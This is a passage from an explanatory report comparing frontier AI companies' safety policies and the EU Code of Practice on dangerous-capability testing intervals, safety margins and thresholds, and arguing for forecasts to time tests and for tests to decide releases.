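Company safety policies mostly require repeated testing, with thresholds for dangerous abilities in general, not for the failure of a filter. Under the scaling policy that Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical safety margin and does not require Anthropic to predict when a model will cross a threshold.

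Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold margin in scale between the models tested and the danger threshold. In October 2024 the company changed the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first, and replaced the margin with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that its techniques could not confidently predict the margin. It thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

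Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, with some exceptions for low-risk releases. Later versions need another assessment if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Setting them requires at least a rough forecast of how fast abilities will grow. Google can move the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up, but its description of the process doesn't specify a fixed interval between tests or how far below the critical level the thresholds should be. This April edition was still the newest in September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026).

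OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires tests before deployment and "appropriate safety margins", again without numbers. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For a model that relies on filtering, one such condition could be reaching the background loss at which the filter is expected to fail.

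OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. The company needs safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and it also needs them during development if the model reaches Critical. The company was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and they may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must also update the risk reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code does not require a separate forecast of how long a data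 filter will work.

### Forecasts or frequent tests?

A laboratory can't test whether its filter has failed until it has trained the model. Using a stricter filter would then mean repeating most of the training, and other safeguards may take months to build. OpenAI's Astra model shows how short the notice can be. One day after concluding that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model, OpenAI announced this publicly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold. The announcements don't show whether OpenAI had expected this result, but a forecast could have given it more time to prepare.

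On the other hand, a test measures the finished system, including its post-training and tools, and does not depend on a trend continuing. Testers may still underestimate a model if they fail to draw out everything it can do. More frequent testing can make this worse, as Anthropic found when testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

Testing at fixed time intervals also becomes riskier as progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples between tests six months apart, but at 81-fold yearly growth it increases ninefold, which would use up most of an 11-fold delay. Scheduling tests by compute or background loss avoids this problem.

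The evidence favours using forecasts to decide when to test and when to start building other safeguards, and using tests to decide whether to release a model. In the illustration, the filter is predicted to fail at a reducible loss of 0.7 nats. A laboratory that wanted a margin of twice the average error would begin intensive testing at about 0.82 nats, which a model reaches with roughly 36% of the compute needed to reach 0.7.

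A company that runs its models on its own servers can also give itself more time if a test goes badly. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back, so its tests before release should include fine-tuning the model on the withheld subject to see how quickly the ability returns.
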